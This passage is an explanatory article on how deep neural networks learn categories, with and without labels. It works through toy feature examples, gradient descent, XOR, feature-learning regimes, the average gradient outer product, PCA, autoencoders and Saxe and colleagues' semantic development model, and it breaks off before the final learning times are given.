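# How deep networks learn categories with and without labels, and what their internal representations contain

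## What does a network have to learn when it learns a category?

A deep neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets its rules by adjusting the numbers inside it, example after example, until the outputs serve some purpose. Very often the purpose is to sort things, such as photographs by the object they show or recordings by the word someone spoke. Psychologists and philosophers studied this kind of sorting in people and animals long before neural networks existed, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from them.

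### Categories and features

*Categorization* (Lupyan, 2026) describes categorizing as treating different things as the same. A kitchen chair and an office chair look different, but English speakers call both chairs. A category is a set of items that some person, animal or machine treats as the same kind. The items in the set are its members, and everything else is a non-member. *To Cognize is to Categorize* (Harnad, 2005) gives a definition that suits machines well, in which a system categorizes when it produces the same output for the same kind of input, rather than for the very same input. A heap of sand that always moves the same way in the same wind is therefore not categorizing. Harnad also requires that the system responded differently at some earlier time.

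Features here are properties of the items themselves, such as having wings, though machine-learning papers often use the same word for patterns inside a network. For an experiment on human learners, Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features*, drew cartoon fish of two invented kinds, Kailfish and Limfish. The tail and the upper fin could each be rounded or straight, the side fin circular or semicircular, and the mouth long or short. Each fish also had clusters of dots whose shape and place varied independently of its kind. In the easiest version, all four body parts went with the kind of fish, while in the hardest only one did and the other three varied freely. A feature is covariant if its value goes with category membership and irrelevant if its value is unrelated to membership.

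Which features are covariant depends on what the non-members are. Lupyan points out that birds have both wings and eyes, but only the wings help to distinguish them from other animals. Eyes would be enough to distinguish birds from stones.

Learning a category therefore means picking up the covariant features and ignoring the rest, which is abstraction. Calling an animal a dog ignores more of its features than calling it a Schnauzer. Harnad illustrates the lack of abstraction with Funes, a Borges character who forgets nothing and cannot see why a dog at one moment should share a name with the same dog a little later. Harnad's other illustration, Watanabe's "Ugly Duckling Theorem", is more useful for thinking about networks. Suppose a cygnet stands between two ducklings. The ducklings are both yellow, but the left-hand duckling and the cygnet are both to the left of the other duckling. If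 one lists every such property and counts them all equally, the cygnet is exactly as similar to each duckling as the ducklings are to each other. Similarity therefore cannot produce a category until some features count more than others. In a network, training and the choice of inputs determine most of this weighting.

People have long disagreed about what unites the members of a category. On the classical view, which Lupyan traces to Plato and Aristotle, a category has necessary and sufficient conditions, which every member meets and no non-member does. Wittgenstein objected that games have no such conditions and are linked by family resemblance, in which each item shares something with some others. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, wrote this pattern as AB, BC, CD, DE and tested for it by having 400 students list the attributes of 120 things, 20 from each of six everyday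 categories such as furniture, fruit and weapons. In four categories, one attribute held for all 20 members; in the other two, none did. Some of the shared attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, did not help distinguish members from other things. Lupyan cautions that Wittgenstein did not mean that sharing enough features makes something a game, but that people impose a definition that suits their purpose. Pérez-Gay, Thériault and colleagues defend the classical view in *How and why does category learning cause categorical perception?*, arguing that without distinguishing features, either everything belongs to every category to some degree or sorting has no objective basis. The attribute lists are weaker evidence against this view than they may seem, because a combination of features can separate members from non-members even when no single feature does. Rosch and Mervis built such a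 case with six letter strings, running from JXPHM to QBLFS, that had no letter common to all six. Students learned to tell these strings from a second set that used entirely different letters, so any one letter was enough to identify a string's set. A network that adds up weighted evidence can handle such a category as readily as one whose members all share a feature.

### A toy category

*Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* (Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues, 2018) uses a task simple enough to specify completely. Each item is a list of N features, each with the value +1 or −1. The k covariant features each have one fixed value in category A and the opposite value in category B. The other N − k features are irrelevant, and each takes either value with equal probability, independently for every item.

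Take N = 10 and k = 2, and let features 1 and 2 be the covariant ones, with the values +1, −1 in category A and −1, +1 in category B. Four items might look like this:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| A2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| B1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
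| B2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A1 and A2 are in the same category but differ on six features, while A1 and B1 are in different categories but differ on only three. Someone who sorted by overall resemblance would wrongly group A1 with B1. Members of the same category are more alike on average, since they differ on four features (half of the eight irrelevant ones) and items from different categories differ on six. But the average is little help in sorting any particular pair.

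Each category has 2⁸ = 256 possible members. Items with the same value on both covariant features (+1, +1 or −1, −1) belong to neither category and never appear in training.

Unlike the features in the toy example, real features come in degrees, and some are much easier to see than others. Pérez-Gay and Thériault's group suspect that these differences in visibility are part of why their human subjects and networks behaved differently in some respects. The toy example is still useful because we know exactly which features matter, and therefore what a network should keep.

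### How an item becomes a point

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve. The result is a single number, the unit's activation. A layer is a set of units that all read the same inputs. In symbols, a layer turns an item x into a list of activations h:

h = f(Wx + b)

where W holds the weights, b the biases, and f is the curve. A deep network stacks several layers, each reading the activations of the one before. The last layer gives the output, and the layers between input and output are the hidden layers.

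Suppose a hidden layer has just two units, with biases of zero, and the curve is the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1. Let the first unit have weight +1 on feature 1, weight −1 on feature 2 and zero elsewhere. Its total is 1 + 1 = 2 for every member of A and −2 for every member of B, so its activation is about 0.96 or −0.96. Let the second unit have weight +1 on feature 3 and zero elsewhere, which gives it an activation of 0.76 or −0.76. The four items then become four pairs of numbers:

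- A1: (0.96, 0.76)
- A2: (0.96, −0.76)
- B1: (−0.96, 0.76)
- B2: (−0.96, −0.76)

We can plot these activations on a plane. An item's list of activations in one layer is its representation in that layer, which places the item at a point in a space with one dimension per unit. In the original ten dimensions, the straight-line distance from A1 to A2 was 4.9, and from A1 to B1 only 3.5. In the plane, these distances are 1.5 and 1.9, so A1 is now closer to A2, a member of the same category, than to B1. If the second unit's weight shrank to zero, A1 and A2 would be at the same point and abstraction would be complete.

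The networks in the paper by Pérez-Gay, Thériault and colleagues took items with 20 features and had three hidden units, so each item became a point in a three-dimensional space. The same idea applies in principle to networks with more units. Deep networks have a separate space for every layer, so a claim about an item's representation needs to name the layer. These spaces can look quite different from one another. *Categorical Perception* (2020) reports almost no trace of the categories in the first layers of a trained network and a strong distortion along category lines in the last ones.

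The weights above came from hand-picking. In practice they start out random, and training improves them with the help of a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from a target. If the target for A1 is 1 and the output is 0.4, a common choice of loss is the squared difference, 0.36. Gradient descent then asks of every weight how the loss would respond to a small change in it. If raising some weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.002, the slope is 0.2, and the procedure moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction:

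new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.1, this weight goes down by 0.02. Backpropagation computes the slopes for all the weights in one pass from the output layer back to the first. Training repeats these steps with another item or batch of items, often many thousands of times. Categories appear in neither the formula nor backpropagation, so whatever pushes a network towards them has to come from the items, the architecture or the target.

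### What the training signal contains

In supervised learning, each item has a correct category label, and the loss compares the network's output with that label. People in the fish experiment received nearly the same supervision. They pressed K or L for each fish and then saw whether they were right. Because there were only two categories, they could infer the correct label even when they were wrong.

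Unsupervised learning uses the items without category labels, so the training signal can contain only how often feature values occur and how often they occur together. A standard example is the autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. The loss is the difference between the input and the output, so the target for item A1 is A1 itself, and the loss doesn't use the category label A.

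Self-supervised learning is the branch of unsupervised learning that takes its training target from the data itself. For example, one can hide feature 2 of item A1 and train the network to predict its value, −1, from the other nine features. Language models are trained this way when they learn to predict the next word of a text. Another common method takes two views of one photograph, such as two crops, and trains the network to give them similar representations. The line between self-supervised and other unsupervised learning is partly a matter of naming. Thériault and colleagues feed their autoencoder corrupted items, score it on how well it restores the originals, and call this unsupervised, though the target comes from the data. Clustering methods that only group items around a few average points have no target to predict, so they are unsupervised but not self-supervised.

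People, too, can apparently learn some categories from exposure alone. Participants in the fish experiment rated pairs of unlabelled fish for dissimilarity before any training, and a few of them then scored above 80% from the start of the sorting task. Pérez-Gay and colleagues take this as a sign that these participants had learned the categories from looking at the fish, although someone who learned very fast from the first few corrections might score much the same.

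Labels tell a learner which way of sorting the items somebody wants, which the items themselves cannot show. In Harnad's example, one may need to sort the same newborn chicks by sex on one occasion and by species on another. Likewise, a person could divide the toy items by feature 7 and call the two halves categories. Only the labels would change, and feature 7 would go from irrelevant to covariant. Sexing chicks is also very hard to learn by looking alone, and experts train for years under masters who correct them.

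### Sorting and representing

There are two separate questions here: how training finds the features that separate members of a category from non-members, and whether the resulting internal representations can be read as a category. A perfect sorting score does not answer the second question.

The score does not show which features the network uses. In the toy category, any one of the k covariant features is enough to sort every item correctly. Pérez-Gay and colleagues note that in their own experiments with people and networks, learning may have reduced the N dimensions to k, or to just one. One network might rely on feature 1 alone while another weighs features 1 and 2 equally, and both would get a perfect score. They would differ only on items with the same value on both features. The first network assigns +1, +1 to A and −1, −1 to B, while for the second the evidence is exactly balanced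 in both cases. No such item appears in training or in an ordinary test, so the difference could go unnoticed.

The score also doesn't measure how much information the network has discarded. In the two-unit layer above, an output unit can sort perfectly using only the first hidden unit, even though the layer still separates A1 from A2 by an irrelevant feature. Deleting the second unit would not change the score.

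A network might even sort the items correctly with hardly any abstraction. A and B together have only 512 possible members, so a large enough network could in effect memorize the answer for each, as Funes would. Testing on items outside the training set guards against this. Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues deliberately overfitted their network, letting it fit a small set of fish drawings too closely. They offer it as a proof of concept, and its success on those drawings is weak evidence about how it would classify new ones.

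Thériault and colleagues require their networks to sort items with at least 99% accuracy, then compare the distances between items in the hidden layer before and after training with labels. Finding out whether a network represents a category requires examining its hidden layers or interfering with them, and the results may well differ between two networks with identical scores.

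## How do labels lead a network to the features that separate members from non-members?

For a single unit trained with labels, we can calculate the first weight change by hand, and it depends only on how often each feature agrees with the label.

### The first step of a single unit

Take the toy category again, with ten features of which the first two are +1, −1 in category A and −1, +1 in category B. Let the label y be +1 for A and −1 for B. A logistic unit has a curve that turns its total into a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the item is in A:

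p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Let the target t be 1 for A and 0 for B. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the unit gave to the correct category, and its slope for the weight on feature j is (p − t) × xⱼ. Gradient descent goes against the slope, so each item pushes the weight by

(t − p) × xⱼ

which is the unit's error times the feature.

If all the weights start at zero, p is 0.5 for every item. The error is then +0.5 for members of A and −0.5 for members of B, or y/2, and the average push on weight j is

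½ × average of (y × xⱼ)

Feature 1 always equals the label, so its weight gets a push of 0.5. Feature 2 is always the opposite of the label, so its weight gets a push of −0.5. A feature that agrees with the label in 90% of items has an average product of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and gets a push of 0.4. For an irrelevant feature, agreements and disagreements would cancel exactly in an infinite sample. With 1,500 items, the average product is typically about 1/√1500 = 0.026 away from zero, which leaves a push of about 0.013 in either direction.

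With a step size of 1, the unit now has weights of 0.5 and −0.5 on the covariant features and about ±0.013 on the other eight. Its total is close to +1 for members of A and −1 for members of B, so it already sorts every item correctly. The weights on the irrelevant features stay small because the changes from different items largely cancel, without any separate step to identify those features.

The cancellation is imperfect, so irrelevant features keep tiny weights, whose combined effect grows with the number of such features. With 10,000 irrelevant features, roughly the number of pixels in a small photograph, these weights would together shift the total by about 1.3 in a random direction, while the useful signal is 1. After one step, the unit would sort only about 78% of new items correctly. Training on a hundred times as many items would cut the random shift to a tenth.

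Learning slows after the first step because the push shrinks with the error. Once the total for a member of A is 1, p is 0.73 and the error is 0.27, so the second step adds only 0.27 to the weight on feature 1. The next two steps add 0.18 and 0.13, and after a hundred steps the error is about 0.005. The weights keep growing, though, because p never reaches 1. The shrinking error also weakens the push for any other feature that predicts the same label, which matters when predictive features compete.

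### When features matter only in combination

Suppose instead that an item is a member if features 1 and 2 match, whatever their values. Computer scientists call this problem XOR, or "exclusive or". The table shows the four cases and a hidden layer that solves the problem.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Label | Label × feature 1 | Label × feature 2 | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
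| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

The products of label and feature average zero in both columns, so a single unit's weights don't change on the first step. More training would not help. The unit's total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and the weighted features cancel when the totals are added over the two matching cases or over the two non-matching cases, leaving 2b each time. The unit would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative, which is impossible because they are equal.

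The match is a covariant feature, but it isn't among the inputs, so the network has to construct it. The hidden units in the table are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative totals with zero. Hidden unit 1 has weights +1, +1 and responds only when both features are +1. Hidden unit 2 has weights −1, −1 and responds only when both are −1. The output unit adds the two activations and subtracts 1.

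### How backpropagation assigns credit

Labels give a target for the output but none for the hidden units. Backpropagation gets around this by calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. For the weight from feature j to hidden unit i, the push from one item is

(t − p) × aᵢ × sᵢ × xⱼ

where aᵢ is the weight from the hidden unit to the output, and sᵢ is the slope of the hidden unit's curve. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. A hidden unit that was inactive on an item, or has no connection to the output, therefore gets no push. In a deeper network a unit affects the output by many paths, and backpropagation adds up their contributions.

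Suppose a hidden unit in the matching problem starts with random weights of 0.3 and 0.1 on the two features and an output weight of 0.2. It is active on (+1, +1) and (+1, −1). While the network's p is still near 0.5, the errors on these cases are +0.5 and −0.5, respectively. The pushes on the first weight cancel, and those on the second average +0.05 over the four cases, so the second weight grows until it exceeds the first. The unit then becomes active on (−1, +1) instead of (+1, −1), and only the first weight grows. The two weights alternate in this way and rise together, which turns the unit into a detector for (+1, +1). If the output weight had been −0.2, the second weight would have fallen below zero and the unit would have become a detector for a mismatch.

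This is also why the weights of a network with hidden layers start at random values. If they all started at zero, the update to each hidden weight would be multiplied by an output weight of zero, and the hidden layer would never change.

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, derive a general version of this process for networks with very small starting weights. Early in training, the change in a hidden unit's weights has two parts. One follows the average of label times incoming activation, as in the single unit. The other multiplies the unit's current weights by a matrix whose entry for inputs j and k is

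average of (y × zⱼ × zₖ)

where z stands for the incoming activations. For the matching problem the first part is zero. The matrix has a 1 for the pair of features 1 and 2 and zeros everywhere else, apart from sampling noise. Repeated multiplication by this matrix stretches the weights along (+1, +1) or (+1, −1), depending on the sign of a random coefficient. Those are the match and mismatch detectors of the worked example, so a feature with no correlation of its own can still gain weight through its partner.

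### Rich and lazy training

A network can reduce its loss by reshaping its hidden layers, as described above (the rich regime), or by leaving them almost unchanged and finding better output weights (the lazy regime). In the lazy regime, the hidden weights move so little that the network behaves as if it were fitting coefficients to a fixed set of features determined by its random initial weights. Training then amounts to kernel regression, which predicts an item's label from its similarity to the training items, using a similarity measure fixed in advance.

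A lazy network with enough hidden units can solve the matching problem, because some random units will happen to respond to the right combinations, but it needs many training items. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites the known result that with d features, kernel regression needs a number of items that grows like d^p to predict a target of degree p. Matching has degree 2, since y = x₁x₂, so 1,000 features require roughly a million items. The matrix of label-weighted pairs reveals the true pair with far fewer. In that matrix, noise in a sample of n items produces false directions with a strength of up to about 2√(d/n), while the true pair has a strength of 1. With 1,000 features and 10,000 items, the noise is about 0.63, so the true pair already stands out. These are order-of-magnitude estimates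 for an idealized problem, but the gap between 10,000 items and a million is large.

Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, prove a related result for items made of class-relevant patterns and background patterns. Gradient descent trains a network to a low error that no linear model can match using a fixed list of polynomially many features chosen without seeing the data. They also show that without the assumed structure in the inputs, no efficient algorithm in a broad class can do even slightly better than chance.

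The size of the starting weights largely determines which regime occurs. Suppose a feature affects the output through the product of one hidden weight and one output weight, and training has to raise this product by 1. If both weights start at 10, each needs to move by only about 0.05. If both start at 0.1, each has to grow about tenfold. Large starting weights therefore let a network fit its labels while its representations hardly change. Large width can have a similar effect, because each hidden unit needs to contribute only a little. Whether it does depends on how the starting weights and step sizes scale with width, and with suitable scaling even infinitely wide networks learn features.

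Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, keeping the first layer of one fixed at its random initial weights. Both fitted the training photographs equally well, but the fully trained network made significantly fewer errors on new ones. Its first-layer weights had become largest on the pixels around the eyes.

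One training run can pass from something like the lazy regime to the rich one. The same researchers trained a network on 500 photographs of airplanes and 53 of trucks, each with a small star in the corner, black or white depending on the class. Accuracy on the training photographs quickly approached 100%, while accuracy on new photographs stayed around 80%. With further training, the weights on the star grew and accuracy on new photographs rose to 99.38%, a delayed improvement called grokking. The network had fitted the training labels long before its first layer picked out the feature that best separated the classes.

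### The average gradient outer product

The glasses paper, which the journal *Science* published in revised form in 2024, proposes a formula for which features a trained layer emphasizes. Let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes of the network's output with respect to the features of item x. (Backpropagation for training uses slopes with respect to the weights.) The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is the matrix

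G = (1/n) × sum over items of ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The matrix's diagonal entry for feature j is the average squared sensitivity of the output to that feature. The entry for features j and k is large in magnitude if the output tends to be sensitive to both features on the same items, and if the two slopes usually have the same sign or usually have opposite signs.

The Neural Feature Ansatz is the claim that training makes WᵀW proportional to G or to a power of G, where W is the layer's weight matrix. Each diagonal entry of WᵀW is the sum of the squared weights on one feature. In the hidden layer built above for the matching problem, the four entries for features 1 and 2 are all 2 in WᵀW. The same entries are all 0.5 in G, if we take the slope of a ReLU as 0 when its total is exactly 0. All other entries in both matrices are zero, so WᵀW = 4G and the ansatz holds exactly. For deeper layers, G uses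 slopes with respect to the activations entering the layer.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the claim on six image tasks and on 121 tabular classification tasks, for which they used networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units. On the tabular tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting smiles, the correlation in the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998. The setup of the tabular tests made a good match more likely, because the first layer's weights started near zero and the researchers subtracted the starting weights before comparing. The published version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, extends the evidence to convolutional and recurrent networks and to language models.

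One experiment tested G by altering the images. A network recognized with 90.79% accuracy whether people in photographs wore lipstick, but G marked the eye region. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 points, while replacing the eye region lowered it by 27.22 points, to a little above chance. So in this case G correctly identified the part of the image the output depended on.

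AGOP can also be used to learn features in a method that otherwise wouldn't. A recursive feature machine fits a kernel predictor, computes its G, uses G to give important directions more weight in the kernel's measure of similarity, and fits again. On the 121 tabular tasks, its average accuracy was 85.37%, compared with 83.76% for the same kind of kernel without feature learning and 79.37% for neural networks. Feature learning therefore accounted for about 1.6 points of the 6-point lead over neural networks, and the kernel for the rest.

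This loop can start even though the first predictor is poor. Zhu and colleagues prove, for features with values of +1 and −1, that G can find the relevant directions long before the predictions are accurate. Suppose the target has degree 4 but its degree-2 part already involves every relevant direction. Finding these directions then takes slightly more than d² items, where d is the number of features, while accurate prediction with the fixed kernel takes about d⁴. With 50 features, that is about 2,500 items to find the directions and about 6 million to predict accurately.

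### Where the formula fails

Some of the match between weights and AGOP follows from the network's structure. The first layer's output reaches the rest of the network only through W, so by the chain rule the AGOP is G = WᵀKW, where K is the corresponding matrix of sensitivities to the hidden units' totals. G is therefore close to WᵀW whenever K is close to the identity matrix, whether or not the network has learned anything.

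Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, measured how much of the match between WᵀW and G comes from training. Their target was a sum of products of neighbouring features in a ring of five, which is related to the matching problem. After training, the similarity between WᵀW and G was 0.93. It fell to 0.53 when they gave K random directions but kept its overall strengths. Training therefore accounts for a good part of the match, though 0.53 is still high for random directions. They attribute the trained part to gradient descent, since each update to W contains the sensitivity of the output to the hidden units, and the accumulated changes line up with K. The match is weaker when starting weights are large, because the unchanged random part then makes up more of W.

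Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the ansatz for linear networks with suitable starting weights. The power of G has to be 1/L for a network with L layers, so no single power works for every depth. They also give a counterexample with ReLUs, in which the target is the sum of two features, each with its negative values replaced by zero. A layer with one hidden unit per feature computes this target perfectly. WᵀW is then the identity matrix, but G has off-diagonal entries that no power can remove. Adding a third hidden unit with an output weight of zero makes the ansatz hold exactly without changing the network's output, so it is hard to treat the formula as a law about what a network has learned.

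The most direct criticism comes from Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, a paper whose authors include Mikhail Belkin, who also worked on the original. They start from weight decay, a common addition to training that constantly shrinks every weight by a small fraction. When training has settled, the shrinking must exactly balance the pushes from the items, which gives

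WᵀW = −(1/nλ) × sum over items of (∇ℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ

where λ is the strength of the decay, hᵢ the activations entering the layer, and ∇ℓᵢ the slopes of the loss with respect to them. This holds by proof, and for networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs it generally matched the final weights better than AGOP did. But it says little about how features develop, because the correlation stays low for most of training and rises only near the end.

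They also built a task on which AGOP fails badly. The target is 0.02 × x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every item is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that item only features 1 and 2 affect the output, so they dominate the average in G. The network still needs large weights on features 3 and 4 for the rare items where those matter. AGOP's similarity to WᵀW was below 0.068, while the new formula's was 0.994. Data this lopsided are unusual, but categories often have rare members. A feature that matters only for those members could have large weights but hardly show up in AGOP.

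### What further layers add

In Dandi and colleagues' account, each layer selects the directions most strongly related to the label, individually or in pairs, and combines them nonlinearly into new activations. The next layer does the same with those activations. Depth therefore helps when the features at every stage are detectably related to the label.

In one toy category, an item is a member if features 1 and 2 match or features 3 and 4 match. The product of each pair's two features and the label averages 0.5, so the first layer can find both pairs and the next can combine them. In a second toy category, an item is a member if both pairs match or neither does. The label is now x₁x₂x₃x₄, and its product with any single feature or pair averages zero. Early training therefore has no correlation to amplify, even though a two-stage network that computes the label is easy to write down.

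Experiments with recursive feature machines give some idea of how many items it takes to find the relevant features. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used 500 items to recover the two relevant features out of 50 in a matching problem, and 50,000 items for a version with four relevant features. With 25,000 items, the machine went through a phase transition, much as neural networks do on such problems.

Dandi and colleagues tested their theory by training networks to tell photographs of animals from photographs of vehicles, using an explicit version of the search in place of gradient descent. With little data and few training steps, this did better than training the layers one at a time by gradient descent. The evidence is weaker for ordinary training, which changes all layers at once. The derivation covers only a short period at the start of training, and it assumes that the weights start very small,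 with each layer's weights much smaller than those of the layer before. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) follows ordinary training for longer, tracking the strongest directions in the weight matrices in tasks from image classification to language modelling. These directions settle earlier than the weaker ones, which fits the idea that a network first finds a few strong predictors and refines the rest later.

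## How can correlated features reveal categories that nobody has labelled?

Training with labels strengthens the weights on features whose product with the label has an average far from zero. Without labels, we can only multiply features with each other. In the toy category, features 1 and 2 always have opposite signs, so their product is −1 for every item, while the product of feature 1 and an irrelevant feature averages zero. We can calculate both averages from the items alone, without knowing that categories A and B exist.

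### Principal components of the toy category

If A and B are equally common, every feature averages zero, and the covariance matrix C simply lists the average product of each pair of features. For the first four features it is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The other six features continue the pattern of features 3 and 4.

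Principal component analysis (PCA) describes the items with new coordinates, each a weighted sum w·x of the features, with weights whose squares add up to 1. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (2018) defines the first coordinate as the one with the largest possible variance, and each later coordinate as the one with the largest variance possible while being uncorrelated with those before it. A coordinate's variance is wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the features. The weight vectors that give these coordinates are eigenvectors of C, which means that multiplying them by C scales them without changing their direction. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, and it equals the coordinate's variance.

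One coordinate gives feature 1 a weight of 1/√2, feature 2 a weight of −1/√2, and the rest zero. It equals √2 for every member of A and −√2 for every member of B, so its variance is 2. A coordinate that follows one irrelevant feature has a variance of 1, and no mixture of features has a variance above 2. The first principal component therefore splits the items exactly into A and B. In general, k covariant features form a block with a leading eigenvalue of k, while each irrelevant feature has an eigenvalue of 1.

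With k = 1, the category has the same eigenvalue as everything else, 1, so PCA can't distinguish it. Correlations can reveal a category only if at least two features go with it, whereas a unit trained with labels would pick out a single covariant feature in one step. PCA also depends on the scale of measurement. Recording feature 3 as ±2 instead of ±1 would raise its variance to 4 and make it the first component.

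### What a small autoencoder learns

The simplest autoencoder has one linear hidden unit, whose activation is the weighted sum of its inputs, w·x. Suppose the unit uses the same weights w to produce the output, and their squares again add up to 1. The output is then (w·x)w, and in the toy category the squared error averages 10 − wᵀCw. Since wᵀCw is the variance of the hidden activation, reducing the error is the same as increasing that variance.

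A unit with the weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 reproduces features 1 and 2 exactly and outputs 0 for the other eight, so its error is 1 on each of those and 8 in total. A unit that copied feature 3 would have a total error of 9. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) restates and proves the general result that, for any set of items, the best weights for a single linear unit lie along a leading eigenvector.

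Now suppose that features 3, 4 and 5 always agree with each other, perhaps because all three depend on the light in a photograph. This block has an eigenvalue of 3. Copying the light leaves an error of 7, compared with 8 for the category, so the unit learns to tell bright photographs from dark ones. Even a larger block can have a smaller leading eigenvalue if its features agree less consistently. If four features each agree with the category in 90% of items, independently of one another, any two of them have an average product of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The leading eigenvalue of their block is 1 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.92, slightly less than the 3 for the light.

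The number of features that vary with the light depends partly on how someone chose to describe the items. In a photograph described pixel by pixel, the light may affect thousands of numbers and the shape of a beak only a few dozen. Watanabe's ugly duckling problem therefore remains, because correlations determine which features count most only after someone has chosen which features to list.

With a second hidden unit, the network could represent both the light and the category, though not necessarily in separate units. The error depends only on the product of the two weight matrices, so mixing the hidden units in any reversible way leaves the error unchanged as long as the output weights undo the mixing. For example, one unit could encode light plus category and the other light minus category. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, 2019) describes this as learning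 the subspace that the top principal directions span, but not the directions themselves. A penalty on squared weights makes the directions recoverable from the decoder, the part of the network that produces the output.

An autoencoder with nonlinear hidden units can still behave much like PCA. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (Refinetti and Goldt, 2022) derives equations for how autoencoders with a few such units learn. In a simulation with 1,000 input dimensions and three hidden units, the error fell in steps, and the plateaus between them matched the error of PCA with a growing number of components. The equations also described training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, very accurately. The derivation is heuristic, and Refinetti and Goldt conjecture but do not prove that the equations are exact for very large inputs. An autoencoder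 with S-shaped activation curves fails if it has to use the same weights for encoding and decoding.

PCA cannot detect some kinds of structure. If two features vary independently and a third is always their product, every pair has an average product of zero. The covariance matrix is then the same as for three unrelated features, even though any two of them determine the third. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* constructs data with a hidden direction that a linear autoencoder misses and a nonlinear one can learn. In that model, the test error doesn't reliably show whether the network has found the hidden direction.

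### A network that predicts features from items

An autoencoder receives an item's features as input and reproduces them. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) analysed a network that receives only an item's identity, such as "canary", and has to predict its features, such as being able to fly. The network has one input unit per item, a hidden layer, and one output unit per feature. Training corrects the predicted features, but no target stands for "bird" or "animal".

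All the units are linear, so the output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers. One matrix could do the same job, but the hidden layer changes how the network gets there. If the step size is small, the average changes in the weights follow

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σx)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁Σx)W₁ᵀ

Σyx is the average of yxᵀ and measures how strongly each feature in y goes with each item in x. Σx is the average of xxᵀ and measures how much the inputs overlap. Time t counts passes through the items, and τ is 1 divided by the product of the number of items and the step size. The bracket contains the associations that the network does not yet reproduce. Each layer's change is also multiplied by the other layer's weights, so a network with tiny weights learns very slowly at first.

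Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs do not overlap, so that Σx is the identity matrix. The solution then depends on the singular value decomposition of Σyx, which writes the matrix as a sum of components:

Σyx = sum over components of s u vᵀ

For each component, v gives every item a position along some distinction, u gives the features that go with the distinction, and the singular value s measures its strength. If the starting weights are small, the components hardly interfere with one another, and the strength a that the network has learned for each one obeys

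τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is near zero and slow again when a approaches s. In between it is fast. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting strength. The time needed to get from a small strength ε to within ε of the final value is approximately

(τ/s) ln(s/ε)

so the network learns strong components sooner. A network without a hidden layer takes τ ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on the strength.

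### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

A small example, which Saxe and colleagues use with all the numbers multiplied by a constant, has four items and seven features:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

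Take this table as Σyx. (The constant would mainly change the unit of time.) To find the components, count the features that items share. Each item shares three features with itself, the canary and the salmon share two, and an animal and a plant share only one. For the component that gives the animals +½ and the plants −½, the squared singular value is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The others follow in the same way. With ε = 0.01, the learning times are:

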